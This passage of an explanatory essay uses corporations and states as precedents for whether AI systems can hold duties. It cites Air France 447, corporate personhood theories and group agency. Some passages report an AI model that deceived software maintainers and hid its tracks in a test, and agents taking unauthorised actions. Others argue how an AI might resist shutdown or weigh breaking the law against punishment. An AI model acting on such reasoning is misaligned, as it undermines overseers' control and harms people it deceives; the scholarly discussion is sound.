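# Corporations and States as Precedents for Giving Duties to AI Systems

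## What it means for a corporation or a state to have a duty

Courts, governments and ordinary speakers treat corporations and states as having duties, even though neither is a human being. A company must pay its taxes and keep its products safe, and a state must honour its treaties. A company or state that breaks such a duty is itself held responsible, whether or not anyone who works there is too. Lawyers call an entity that can hold rights and duties in its own name a *legal person*. For several decades, a small number of lawyers and philosophers have asked whether the practice could extend to artificial intelligence (AI), so that an AI system would itself have duties, above all the duty to obey the law. The system would then be the *subject* of those duties. A dog, by contrast, has no duties, and its owner has the duty to keep it from biting.

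On 21 May 2026 the appeal court in Paris convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter over the crash of Air France flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The crew, flying by hand on wrong readings, stalled the aircraft, and it fell into the Atlantic. The court's summary of the ruling (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026) described the offence as causing the deaths through clumsiness, inattention, negligence or breach of a duty of care that law or regulation imposes. Each company received the maximum fine, 225,000 euros, and no individual stood trial with them. Before the first trial, *Families seek truth as Airbus, Air France face trial over 2009 crash* (Vaux-Montagny and Schaeffer, 2022) reported that one victim's father was angry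 that no company executives would be tried. He said there was no one to arrest because both companies had changed directors since the crash.

The faults that the court listed in a second document, *Les fautes retenues* (2026), are hard to attribute to a person. Air France had not trained its crews for iced-up sensors at high altitude. Several of its crews had met the problem in 2008 and 2009 and reported it, but the airline had no working process for turning those reports into warnings for other pilots. Airbus had underestimated how serious the failure was and was slow to tell the airlines what it knew. One can imagine an instructor at Air France who taught the syllabus as it stood, a manager who wrote the syllabus before the first report came in, and a clerk who filed the reports and had no say over training. Each might have done the job passably. But there was no link between the reports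 and the training, and the airline is the obvious candidate for who had the duty to provide one.

The ruling leaves open whether anyone else also had a duty. French law ties a company's guilt to human conduct. *Responsabilité pénale de la personne morale*, by the law firm Soulier Avocats, describes the company's responsibility as indirect, arising from offences that its governing bodies or representatives commit on its behalf, and those people can be guilty as well. Airbus (2026) objected that investigating judges had dismissed the case in 2019, and both companies said they would appeal to France's highest court. Still, it is ordinary for courts to hold companies responsible in this way. On 28 September 2026, a Paris criminal court fined the airline Swiftair the same 225,000 euros over the deaths of 116 people in a 2014 crash in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, as France-Guyane's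 *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026) reported.

### Duty, liability, responsibility and political obligation

People who talk about such cases slide between several words, and the difference matters a good deal once the defendant is a machine.

A *duty* is a requirement to do something or refrain from doing it, and whoever owes the duty does wrong by failing to meet it. Duties may come from law, morality or both. *Liability* is exposure to a legal consequence such as a fine or damages. *Responsibility*, as used here, is what makes blame appropriate. It requires that whoever acted could judge right from wrong, had the relevant information and had control over the act. *Political obligation* is a moral duty to obey the law of a legitimate authority because it is the law, and not only from fear of penalties.

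Liability can exist without blame. Under strict liability, a victim can recover damages without showing that anyone was at fault. International air law applies this rule up to a set sum, so an airline must pay for a passenger's death even if it did everything right. Air France had compensated the families of flight 447's victims before the trial opened, and still maintained that it had committed no criminal fault. Even something nobody would blame could be liable. In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, the American legal scholar Lawrence Solum (1992) suggests that a tree could be liable for the damage a falling branch does, because that would induce somebody to call the tree trimmer.

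Duties can also exist without a sanction, which counts against the view that having a duty just means facing a penalty. The French penal code makes legal persons answer for offences "except the State". The State still has legal duties, such as keeping its treaties and paying its debts, but no criminal court can fine it for breaching them. In the first trial over flight 447, the court found in 2023 that Airbus and Air France had made some errors of "imprudence", but it saw no indisputable causal link with the crash and acquitted them, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

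A company can also pay the penalty for breaching a duty without ever having fulfilled the duty. *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (Insurance Journal, 2026) notes that the 2026 fines came to a few minutes of either company's revenue. If Air France pays in full, it will have complied with the sentence, but no payment can now fulfil its duty of care, which was to train its pilots before June 2009.

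Someone can fail in a duty without being responsible for the failure. A driver who has a stroke at the wheel and runs a red light has failed in a duty to stop, but does not deserve blame.

Political obligation, a moral reason to obey the law as such, is the easiest of these to overlook because behaviour doesn't reveal it. Kant distinguished between acting in accordance with a duty, whatever the motive, and acting from duty, and *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) applies this distinction to the debate about machines. An airline that trains its pilots only because its insurer insists does everything the law requires, but its training records will not show whether it also has a political obligation to obey. A legal duty can also exist without any political obligation. If a dictatorship's statute orders telephone companies to hand over the names of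 dissidents, the companies have a legal duty to do so, but hardly a moral one.

### Three claims about what can have duties

"Air France had a duty to train its pilots" can express three different claims.

The *legal claim*, that the law can treat a thing as having duties, is the least demanding of the claims. Solum notes that in maritime law a court can find a ship "guilty". He draws on the classic discussion by the jurist John Chipman Gray, who defined a legal person as a subject of legal rights and duties but doubted the point of placing duties on an object. A ship cannot understand the law or act on it. Solum replies with the example of the tree and its trimmer, in which a duty formally placed on a thing may still influence the people around it. This reply gives the practice a purpose, but it concedes that the thing itself does nothing to fulfill the duty.

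The *agency claim* is that the entity is an agent, able to act on its duties. The philosopher Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes two grades of agency. An intentional agent has something that functions as beliefs and goals, and acts on them. A moral agent can also reason about what it ought to do. Only a moral agent can act on a duty as a duty, because an entity can be very good at reaching its goals without being able to consider whether its actions are permissible.

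The *moral claim* is that the thing morally ought to obey. Solum suggests in a footnote that duties may exist only where there is temptation to overcome. A program that manages investments is not tempted to steal them, so on this view it has no duty to refrain, and speaking of its "legal duty" would separate the legal meaning of "duty" from the moral one. Solum does not endorse this view and gives a good reason for hesitating, which is that God could not have moral duties either, and many theists would reject that.

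None of the three claims implies the others. The guilty ship satisfies only the legal claim. A smuggling ring may plan and act as a unit, and so satisfy a good part of the agency claim, though no court recognises it as a legal person. The telephone company under the dictatorship has a legal duty and the ability to act on it, but morally ought to refuse. A conviction like that of Air France, however solid, is therefore only weak evidence about moral duty. Solum warned in 1992 against "an easy or unthinking move from a legal conclusion to a moral one". Fourie sees the reverse mistake in recent work on AI, where writers tend to assume that agency must mean moral agency and so overlook the possibility that a system could act in law without being a moral agent.

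### Where the comparison with AI comes from

Solum credits the first hint of the idea to Christopher Stone, who argued in 1972 that trees should be able to sue and wondered in a footnote whether the same analysis would suit computers. Solum's own paper was the first long treatment in law. It imagines an AI that gradually takes over the work of a trustee, someone who manages property for another's benefit. The program first helps a human trustee, then gives investment advice that the human must follow, and finally the person setting up the trust leaves the human out. American law already let corporations and governments serve as trustees, so a trustee did not have to be human, although Solum observed that corporations have human directors. Solum argued that the program could buy insurance to cover its carelessness, and so take on both the duty and the liability. Theft was harder, because one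 cannot jail a program and it seemed odd to say that it deserves punishment. But Solum had the same doubt about corporations, even though criminal courts convict them.

An early paper by Chopra and White noted that corporations need others to act for them, and that children, who are also legal persons, may need someone else to exercise their legal capacities. The legal philosopher Migle Laukyte made the comparison between artificial agents and organisations systematic. *Artificial agents* (Laukyte 2014) approached artificial agents through their capacities. *Artificial agents among us* (Laukyte 2017) argued that if artificial agents meet the conditions on which we recognise organisations as agents with rights, it is inconsistent to refuse them similar recognition. The argument is mainly about rights, but it also involves duties, since an agent with a right to make contracts must also have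 a duty to perform them.

List went further in 2021 and suggested treating organisations as a special case of artificial intelligence, so that an AI system, like a company, might under certain conditions be a responsible moral agent. List therefore argues that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if their makers have engineered them to be moral agents, or if somebody else has assumed liability, or both. The comparison can also lead to the opposite conclusion. List mentions Hakli and Mäkelä, who argued in 2019 that neither robots nor organisations are morally responsible. By July 2025 the subject had its own workshop at Oxford, the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025).

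Solum could call the question "only theoretical" in 1992 because no program then had the abilities that would make a judge take it seriously. That reason no longer holds, because an AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions over many steps with little human input, can now do much of what Solum had to imagine, including reading its mail, placing orders, making payments and looking up the law. Undark (2026) describes OpenClaw, software that gives such agents lasting memory and broad permissions, often on behalf of users who do not understand the security risks. Some agents have also done things that a prosecutor would look into if a person had done them. Fourie describes a British government test of Mythos 5, an unreleased model from the company Anthropic. The model researched the people who maintained a piece of software, invented several identities, tried to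 persuade one of the maintainers to approve malicious code and, when challenged, altered its earlier activity to look harmless. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed other incidents from 2026 in which AI systems took unauthorised and in some cases illegal actions outside their test environments. According to Fourie, nobody has attributed those actions to anyone, including the companies and the developers who set up the tests. In the case of flight 447, by contrast, a court did identify who had broken a duty, although this took seventeen years.

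### The argument from precedent

The reasoning that Solum, Laukyte and List explore in their different ways comes down to four premises:

1. Corporations and states have duties of their own.
2. They have them because of certain features.
3. AI systems have those features or can be given them.
4. No other difference between organisations and AI systems defeats the comparison.

If all four are true, AI systems can have duties of their own too.

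How much this argument establishes depends on which of the three claims "duties" is used to make. If the duties are legal, premise 1 is close to undeniable, since companies such as Airbus and Air France have them, but the conclusion is only that a legislature could give AI systems legal duties too, as ships have had. If they are moral, the conclusion is far more interesting, but premise 1 is disputed. It is easy to prove the premise in the legal sense and then mistakenly draw the conclusion in the moral sense.

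Premise 2 also has a difficulty. Companies may have duties because they can reason about rules and act on them. Or legislators may simply have found it convenient to have one defendant with a bank account instead of a thousand employees. In that case, the relevant features are a name, an address and some money. Someone could quickly give an AI system all three, but they would do nothing to make it law-abiding.

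Premise 4 is open-ended, so nobody can prove it outright. We can only examine the differences between organisations and AI systems that look serious. Laukyte concedes a large difference, which is that an organisation can make moral judgements through its members, while an AI system has no members.

The following sections take the premises roughly in order. Premise 1 has a legal side, covered in the discussion of legal personality and of states, and a moral side, which depends on whether corporations are obliged to obey the law or only to pay the penalty for breaking it. The conditions for an organisation to be an agent, and to be responsible for its breaches, are relevant to premise 2. They are also relevant to premise 3, because one can check an AI system against the same conditions. The discussion of premise 4 is the longest, and covers how a corporation's duties reach the people who carry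 them out, what changes when no human carries out the act, and what happens when AI agents manage the company. Legal personality comes first because the rest of the comparison assumes that something other than a human being can hold a duty.

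## Legal personality and duties without rights

Roman towns could own property and make contracts in their own names, and in *Legal Personhood* (2023) the legal scholar Visa Kurki counts them among the first corporations. Medieval monasteries needed the same status because monks could not own anything, so the monastery itself had to own its fields. The legal mechanics of giving duties to something that is not human are no harder, and they do not require it to have a mind. Lawmakers give it a name under which people can deal with it and sue it, decide which acts count as its own, and usually let it own assets it can pay from.

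Lawyers have argued for more than seven centuries about what exactly has a corporation's duties. The four main theories each give a different reason why a corporation can have duties, and only some of those reasons also apply to AI systems.

### Four theories of the corporation

The *fiction theory* goes back to Pope Innocent IV, who reigned from 1243 to 1254. Asked whether the Church could excommunicate a cathedral chapter as well as the priests in it, Innocent held that it could not, because a chapter had neither a body nor a will and was only a *persona ficta*, a fictional person. In *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality*, the American philosopher John Dewey (1926) points out that Innocent wanted every member excommunicated individually, because a ban on the chapter itself would have hurt nobody. In the nineteenth century, the German jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny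 gave the theory its modern form. He held that only human beings have the inner freedom that makes a real person, and that the law treats a corporation *as if* it were one.

An AI system could be a fictional person as easily as a chapter of clergy could. But Innocent IV's fictional person could own fields but not sin, and he punished its members when it did wrong. An AI system has a developer, an owner and users instead of members, and any of them may have had no part in what it did.

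The *concession theory* holds that a corporation's legal powers come from the state. Dewey traces it to the rise of national states, whose rulers saw guilds and religious orders as rivals and insisted that the state had granted any power these bodies held. In the Dartmouth College case of 1819, the US Supreme Court called a corporation an artificial being "existing only in contemplation of law". *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman 2026) quotes this line for the fiction and concession theories together, but Dewey keeps them apart, because a concession theorist can accept that corporations are real as long as their legal powers come from the state. On this view, a legislature may create AI persons on whatever terms it likes, such as requiring insurance or an off switch. Legislators have similarly used corporate charters to place restraints on banks, insurers and railways that would have been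 hard to impose on individuals.

According to the *aggregate theory*, a company is just people acting together under contracts. Chesterman cites Ronald Coase's 1937 article "The Nature of the Firm" for this view, and Kurki finds it in the American politician Mitt Romney's remark "Corporations are people, my friend". If a company's duties are shorthand for the duties of its members, corporations have no duties of their own and so would not be a precedent for giving duties to AI systems.

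The German jurist Otto von Gierke and his English interpreter F. W. Maitland held the opposite view, the *real-entity theory*. In Maitland's summary, a corporate body is a real person that can form a will and act on it. The law recognises this person rather than creating it. This is the only one of the four theories under which the precedent might give a reason why some AI systems *should* have duties. If a company qualifies because it has a will of its own, a machine with one ought to qualify too. This theory also requires the most proof, about both companies and machines.

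Dewey doubted that choosing among the theories would settle anything, because lawyers had used each of them for opposite purposes. People who wanted trade unions to pay damages argued that a union was a real person, while people who wanted to stop collective bargaining or keep union funds out of the courts' reach argued that it was only a number of separate individuals. The same could easily happen with AI. A developer might argue that its system is a real agent to avoid liability in a lawsuit, then deny it to avoid paying the system wages.

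### "Person" as whatever the law makes it mean

Dewey held that "person" in law "signifies what law makes it signify". He compared it to the word "dry", which has its own meaning when applied to wine, so a wine can be dry even though it is a liquid. In the same way, a legal person is whatever has legal rights and duties (Maitland called it a "right-and-duty-bearing unit"), whether or not it would count as a person in psychology or theology.

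If Dewey is right that legal personality is a matter of stipulation, the legal version of the argument from precedent succeeds easily. But the fact that lawmakers stipulated personality for companies would then be no evidence that doing so for software is wise. Chesterman accepts both points, arguing that most legal systems could make an AI system a legal person, but that none has to and, at present, none should.

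The best-known attempt to use this freedom was a European Parliament resolution of 16 February 2017. It asked the European Commission to consider, among other options, "creating a specific legal status for robots in the long run", so that the most sophisticated autonomous robots could be "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. The text, which Kurki (2019) quotes at length in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, is more cautious than its reputation, since it asked for a study and created no status. It still drew enough opposition for Politico to describe Europe in 2018 as divided over the idea. The main objection, given by Chesterman, is that if a self-driving car were its own legal person, the manufacturer could argue that the car should pay the damages, which would be "an empty formality" if the car owned nothing.

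The Commission never took up the proposal. *Beyond Personhood* (Baeyaert, 2025) describes a retreat from electronic personhood towards rules that bind the people and companies behind high-risk systems, and treats the Commission's withdrawal of its draft AI Liability Directive in 2025 as part of that retreat. But the withdrawal is weak evidence on whether a robot can have duties, because on Baeyaert's own account companies had resisted the directive for fear of lawsuits and limits on innovation.

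Under a Virginia statute, a delivery robot on a pavement has "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian". The philosopher David Gunkel takes this to mean that the legislature gave the robots rights and responsibilities. Kurki is sceptical, noting that under the same statute even bicycles have rights. Using an idea from the legal theorist Hans Kelsen, he reads the clause as an abbreviation that let the legislature apply the rules for pedestrians to robots without writing them all out again. Someone who drives over a robot will presumably compensate its owner rather than the robot.

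Dewey had a test for whether calling something a legal person makes a difference, though writers who quote his slogan tend to leave it out. He asked why molecules and trees are not legal persons if the word can mean anything, and answered that they "would continue to behave exactly as they do" whether or not anyone ascribed duties to them. Human beings and corporations act differently depending on what duties they have. This test is stricter than Solum's, which a tree could pass because its owner would have it trimmed to fulfill a duty ascribed to it.

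Dewey's test gives different results for different AI systems. A delivery robot with the crossing rules written into its code is like the tree, because if Virginia changes the rules, the robot carries on as before until an engineer updates it. An AI agent that looks up the current law before acting, and adjusts its actions accordingly, is closer to the company. A legal stipulation can change such an agent's behavior directly, which is some reason to think that the stipulation would not be pointless.

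In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) follow Dewey and set aside the question of what a person really is. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can take apart and reassemble for each kind of entity. Their main example is an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running years after its owner has died. If it then causes harm, there is nobody to sue. Maritime law faced a similar problem, since a ship's owner might be abroad or hidden behind shell companies, and solved it by letting courts arrest the ship. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could seize an AI system's operating funds or "arrest" its software.

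Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, deny that lawsuits against ships make the ship a legal person. American courts have also heard *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*, and nobody thinks the casks had responsibilities. This form of lawsuit gives a court power over property whose owner is absent or unknown. The victim gets paid whether or not the ship counts as a person. But the ship is a precedent for liability, and seizing an ownerless AI system's funds would not establish that the system had owed anyone a duty.

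### The legal actor

Most definitions of a legal person mention rights and duties together, but it is possible to have one without the other. Kurki also thinks of legal personhood as a bundle, and divides it into passive and active parts. A baby has only *passive* legal personhood. Others may not harm or own her, she can own property, and someone can sue in her name. *Active* legal personhood belongs to those who can act in law for themselves. It combines the power to do things like sign contracts with legal responsibility for what one does. Kurki calls this responsibility *onerous* legal personhood. The question for AI is whether something could have only the onerous part.

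*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the law could impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights. It proposes treating them as *legal actors*, meaning entities that have legal duties and whose actions the law attributes to the entities themselves. The law already protects children, people in comas, human corpses and some rivers while imposing few or no duties on them, and the paper reasons that an entity can likewise have duties without rights. To have duties, an entity needs to be able to reason about the law and adjust its behaviour, which is much the same condition as Dewey's. Existing AI systems can do this to some degree.

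O'Keefe and colleagues respond to the objection that an AI system is a tool, and that we don't blame a knife for a stabbing. They agree about ordinary knives. But if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder, and could retract its blade, it would seem "perfectly reasonable to require it to do so".

The example is less decisive than it first appears. If such knives existed, a legislature would more naturally require manufacturers to fit the retracting blade and make sure it worked. The duty would then fall on a company, as it does with brakes and smoke alarms, and the knife would just be a safe product. O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to have duties of this kind too. They argue that the agent should also have duties because otherwise a developer could create something that does a human employee's work, with the same access to money and records, but has none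 of the employee's legal duties.

That is a good reason to have a standard for the agent's conduct, but a weaker reason to say that the agent itself owes the duty. A statute could require developers to ensure that their agents do nothing that would be illegal for a person, and every duty in it would belong to a developer. The agent's "duty" would then be shorthand, like the Virginia robot's. The legal-actor proposal is more useful where duties on developers are weak or hard to enforce. O'Keefe and colleagues are most worried about government, where immunity often protects officials and the state from lawsuits.

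### Whether an AI system can intend anything

Many legal duties refer to a state of mind. Fraud requires knowledge or recklessness, and murder usually requires intent. If AI systems have no mental states, they can't breach these duties, and there seems to be little point in imposing them.

O'Keefe and colleagues reply in stages, conceding more at each one. They first argue that many of the mental states that matter in law are functional. To intend something is, at least in large part, to have a plan or disposition to bring it about and to avoid what would frustrate it. An AI agent could have such a disposition whether or not it feels anything. If an agent keeps trying to persuade a vulnerable person to send money to its user, it is hard to describe its behavior without saying that it intended to get the money.

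If someone still denies that this is real intention, O'Keefe and colleagues ask which way of imputing mental states would best protect people, whatever the metaphysical truth. Courts already take this approach with corporations. They attribute guilty minds to them, despite long-standing philosophical objections, because it is useful to separate blameworthy companies from blameless ones.

Courts cannot look into human minds, so they infer intent from outward evidence. They could do the same for an AI agent, using its instructions, its training and its *chain of thought*, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. A rule might treat an agent as knowing whatever information someone has put into it, much as a New Jersey court held in 1952 that a corporation has notice of what is in its own records. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that a chain of thought may not accurately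 reflect how the model reached its answer. An innocent-looking one is therefore poor evidence of innocence. They would let courts weigh the chain of thought alongside other evidence, including findings from *interpretability*, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour.

Their last reply is that the mental element may be unnecessary. An agent that never makes a false statement to obtain someone's property complies with the law on deceptive business practices, regardless of its mental state, if any. Lawmakers could write a separate code for AI agents based only on outward conduct, or on what a reasonable person with the same information would have expected to happen.

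This is probably enough to make the duties workable, but it changes what a breach means. A human fraudster is guilty partly because he knew he was lying. Convicting an AI agent under a code with no mental elements would establish that it broke a rule, but not whether it deserved blame.

### Slavery and the growth of corporate rights

O'Keefe and colleagues cite slave law in the United States as a historical case of legal duties without rights, and they reject it as a model for AI or anything else. Kurki slightly qualifies the claim that enslaved people had no rights. American states before the Civil War could prosecute them for crimes, but those convicted could appeal. The duties existed for other people's benefit, since criminal liability protected slave owners and third parties.

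The case establishes that duties with almost no rights are legally coherent, because a legal system enforced them for generations, but this is little comfort. Even a regime built to deny people rights gave some defendants a right of appeal once it had decided to put them on trial. An AI system that had to answer for itself in court might also need at least some procedural rights for the hearing to be more than a formality.

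Whether denying rights to AI systems would be wrong in a way similar to slavery depends on whether they have interests. Slavery was monstrous because its victims were people, with every interest that rights protect. If an AI agent has no interests, withholding rights does not harm it. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open that some AI systems could have interests that the law ought to protect. Chesterman warns that comparing AI with oppressed human beings can trivialise what the struggle for human rights achieved.

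O'Keefe and colleagues also raise a practical doubt, which they credit to the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein. Even if lawmakers can give AI agents duties without rights, they may not be able to keep it that way, because there may be a strong temptation to grant rights once AI agents matter economically and socially.

Corporations are the natural test of this prediction. They have always had rights as well as duties, since people created them largely to own property in common. But they later gained quite different rights, including religious liberty, which the people who chartered railways in the 1830s were not trying to give them. In the 1880s the US Supreme Court declared that corporations were "persons" covered by the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. In *Citizens United*, in 2010, it struck down limits on corporate election spending because they violated corporations'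 freedom of speech. *Corporate Person-hood and Constitutional Rights for Corporations* adds the *Hobby Lobby* case, in which the court held that a chain of craft shops had religious liberty under a federal statute and could leave birth control out of its employees' health plan.

This history supports Rozenshtein's worry, though it doesn't show that such growth is inevitable. Kurki notes that business corporations are legal persons in Europe, but that European human rights doctrine typically does not treat them as holders of human or constitutional rights. Each American extension also benefited people who could pay lawyers to argue for it. An AI agent that owns nothing cannot hire a lawyer, but its owner can, and might profit if a court found that the agent had a right to speak or trade.

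### Whether duties can take hold without rights

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that giving AI systems only duties would fail for a more basic reason. The paper considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as capable as humans at most economically valuable work, and assumes that such systems will by default have goals that humans do not share.

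Under present law, an AI system is its developer's property. A company that finds its system shares only 40 per cent of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. The system can foresee this and has reason to resist, because it cannot pursue its goals after being shut down or reprogrammed. The company can foresee that resistance. Salib and Goldstein model the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, though both would be better off if neither attacked.

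Now suppose that a legislature adds a duty to behave well, with a penalty for breaking it. An AI system that weighs costs and benefits will obey only if

*gain from the breach < chance of getting caught × (value of obeying − value of being punished)*

where the values measure how well its goals fare in each case. Take some invented numbers. A breach is worth 2 to the system, the chance of getting caught is one half, and the punishment is shutdown, which is worth 0. If humans leave obedient systems running, and that is worth 10, the threat costs the system 5 and it obeys. But if the company will replace it next month anyway, obeying may be worth only 1. The threat then costs it one half, and it breaks the law. A harsher statute does not help, because the system already expects the worst that the law can do.

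Salib and Goldstein would make obedience worth more to AGIs by letting them make contracts, own property and sue for basic wrongs, as corporations do. A bare right not to be shut down would not be enough. Humans could not credibly promise to honour it as AI grew more powerful, and what one side gained from it the other would lose. Trade benefits both sides. Humans might provide computing power in return for a cure for a disease, and each side would then have a reason to keep the other around for future deals. AGIs would also need to own property before a court could fine them. Salib and Goldstein conclude that these rights are a prerequisite for imposing duties on AGIs, though they say the rights would not remove every risk of conflict.

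Kurki's 2019 chapter seems to contradict them, but the two positions are compatible. The chapter suggests that the threat of being disabled could deter an AI system that had duties but no rights, even one with no interest in its own survival, because the system would recognise that being disabled would thwart its goals. Whether this threat works depends on whether obedient systems can expect to keep running. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how developers will treat their systems, and developers could change that without giving anyone legal rights.

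O'Keefe and colleagues would avoid the problem by having developers build agents with "a strong motivation to obey the law", so that obedience doesn't depend on threats. Kurki discusses a version of this idea as the "angelic ideal" and finds it fragile. A programmer could refuse to build such a system, and an honest programmer could be mistaken about the law. Perfect obedience is also not always desirable. Kurki imagines a hotel owner who breaks a contract by moving a family to a discounted room across the road so that a party of twelve can stay together, which leaves everyone better off.

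Designing AI systems to follow the law and giving them incentives to follow it suit different kinds of system. An agent already disposed to follow the law doesn't need contract rights as an incentive. One that only calculates its own advantage needs a reason to comply, and Salib and Goldstein are right that punishment alone is a poor reason if obeying means being replaced. It may be hard to tell which kind of agent one has, which is a reason for caution about both proposals. Giving a misaligned system property and contract rights also gives it resources. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has a related worry that AI rights would eventually mean "we're not allowed to shut them down", which *Thanks to Rights-Balancing* quotes in order to dispute. Salib and Goldstein do not rest their case on a right against shutdown, but a system that could sue for damage to its interests might well try to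 contest a shutdown.

### Fictional personhood or legal identity

If AI systems are to have rights as well as duties, someone must decide what kind of legal person they would be. Alexander and colleagues distinguish two kinds and hold that nothing can be both at once. *Fictional* persons, such as companies, are "constituted by law", and the law can abolish them. Non-fictional persons, such as human beings, are "recognized by law", and their standing depends on facts about their nature rather than a legislature's decision. The sign of that recognition is *legal identity*, which for human beings normally begins when their birth is registered and brings basic rights such as the right to life and freedom from slavery.

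They ask which option would keep the law coherent. Every legal system that has ruled on the matter classes AI systems as objects, and they think this is manageable for now. It will become harder to manage if people want to marry their companion robots or leave them an inheritance, since nobody can do either with an object. This is a reason to consider personhood for some very humanlike machines. It is a much weaker reason to consider it for an agent that processes invoices, even if that agent is able to break the law.

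The corporate precedent supports only the fictional kind of personhood, and the duties may fall to human beings rather than to the thing declared a person. Alexander and colleagues argue that when a legislature makes a river a person, the legal person is strictly speaking an organisation of human beings with rights and duties concerning the river, and the water remains an object. Kurki gives a similar example in which Mary, who runs a veterinary practice, sets up a one-person company, Mary Inc., to keep her business debts apart from her own. This creates a second legal person but not a second agent. Mary Inc. is another set of rights and duties through which Mary acts, so if it has a duty to keep its medicines locked up, Mary has to lock the cupboard. A legislature could quickly register an AI system as a company of this sort, but whether the company could carry out its duties would depend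 on whether the system, or somebody else, could act for it as Mary does for Mary Inc.

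## When an organisation is an agent distinct from its members

If Mary runs Mary Inc. alone and it buys an X-ray machine, her beliefs and plans fully explain the purchase. A large airline seems different because its timetable, fleet and training syllabus came out of many decisions by people who mostly never met, some of whom left years ago. But the airline's acts may still be only the acts of its staff, as the aggregate theory holds. In that case, the precedent could provide only a legal form for AI systems.

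### Three conditions and a decision structure

List and the philosopher Philip Pettit set out three conditions of agency in their book *Group Agency* (2011). An agent has states that represent how things are, which work as its beliefs, and states that motivate it, which work as its desires or goals. It can also act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. List gives the example of someone who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen, and goes to get it.

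The conditions don't mention consciousness or a brain, and they don't require moral agency. Many animals meet them, and the book's first example of an agent is a robot.

A company can have information without believing it, because a belief in this sense has to be able to guide action. Air France had its pilots' reports of iced-up sensors on file, but the reports had no effect on training, so it seems more accurate to say that the airline stored the information than that it believed it. The legal rule that a company has notice of its own records may still be a good one, even when the company could not use the information in them.

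In 1979 the American philosopher Peter French argued that a company's intentions are found in its *internal decision structure*, which every company has and which consists of two parts. One is the organisation chart, which lays out the posts, who reports to whom and who decides what. The other is a set of rules for recognising a decision as the company's own, such as a requirement that the board vote for it in line with established policy. In French's example, a few executives vote on whether Gulf Oil will join a uranium cartel. Each may have private reasons for his vote, but if they vote to join, follow the procedure and keep to company policy, then Gulf Oil has joined the cartel for its own reasons.

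French borrowed the philosopher Donald Davidson's idea that one event can have several true descriptions and is somebody's action if it is intentional under at least one of them. "Three men raised their hands" and "Gulf Oil joined a cartel" can describe the same event.

Critics replied that companies often don't follow their organisation charts when making decisions. The chief executive may settle a matter over lunch, with the board approving it afterwards. This is a good reason not to take the chart literally, though French could treat the lunches as part of the real structure. A more serious difficulty is that two descriptions of an event don't require two agents. "Mary signed a cheque" and "Mary Inc. paid its rent" also describe one event, and only Mary acted. French's structure is enough to identify which acts count as the company's, but a further argument is needed to show that the company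 is an agent *as well as* its executives.

### The indispensability argument

List offers one with two premises:

1. We cannot make sense of how certain organised groups behave unless we ascribe intentional agency to them.
2. If we need to ascribe a property to something in order to explain its behaviour, we are provisionally justified in believing that it really has that property.

It follows that we are provisionally justified in believing that those groups really are agents.

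The evidence for premise 1 comes from the social sciences. Economists model a firm as a single agent that maximises its profit, and a firm may fit that model better than any human being does. Scholars of international relations model the Cold War as a game between two players, the United States and the Soviet Union. The premise covers only groups whose behaviour can't be explained without treating the group as an agent. It leaves out pedestrians who happen to be on the same street, and also strikers and villagers who cooperate on a shared project, because what each person wants is enough to explain what happens. An organisation can qualify even if its members disagree. A political party full of feuds may still pursue a policy that can be explained only by treating the party as one agent.

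The main objection to premise 1 is that talk of group agents is convenient but unnecessary. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, compares such talk to thermodynamics. The gas laws are a short way to describe a gas, but physicists can derive them from the statistical behaviour of its particles. Spiegel thinks that with enough research, perhaps with AI's help, we could likewise describe what groups do in terms of their members, even if the description became extremely long.

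This may well be right, but the comparison weakens the argument less than it seems to. Physicists who derived the gas laws from the motion of molecules learned what temperature is and did not conclude that gases have none. The objection also depends on what "indispensable" means. If it means that nobody could do without group agents, even with unlimited data about every employee, premise 1 is probably false. If it means that no explanation we have without them works as well, the premise is plausible for large firms and states.

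Premise 2 comes from a general view in the philosophy of science that our best theories are the best guide to what exists. We believe in gravity and electromagnetic fields, for example, because physics cannot explain certain things without them. Spiegel replies that a level of description can be useful without being a further level of existence. Some useful agents are not real. Macroeconomists, for example, have long modelled all the households in a country as one "representative" consumer without believing that this consumer exists. Moen (2023) takes a similar view of groups in *Groups as fictional agents*, against List and Pettit.

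List could answer that the representative consumer is not indispensable, because economists can also build models with many different households. That answer is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend entirely on premise 1 again. The justification is also only provisional, so a good enough account of firms in terms of individuals would remove it. A realist about group agents therefore has reason to look for a feature of groups that such an account could not explain. The most discussed candidate comes from the mathematics of voting.

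### The discursive dilemma

Suppose that a court of three judges has to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract (*p*) and the defendant's conduct breached it (*q*). The judges, A, B and C, vote like this:

| | *p*: valid contract | *q*: breach | *p and q*: liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
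| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

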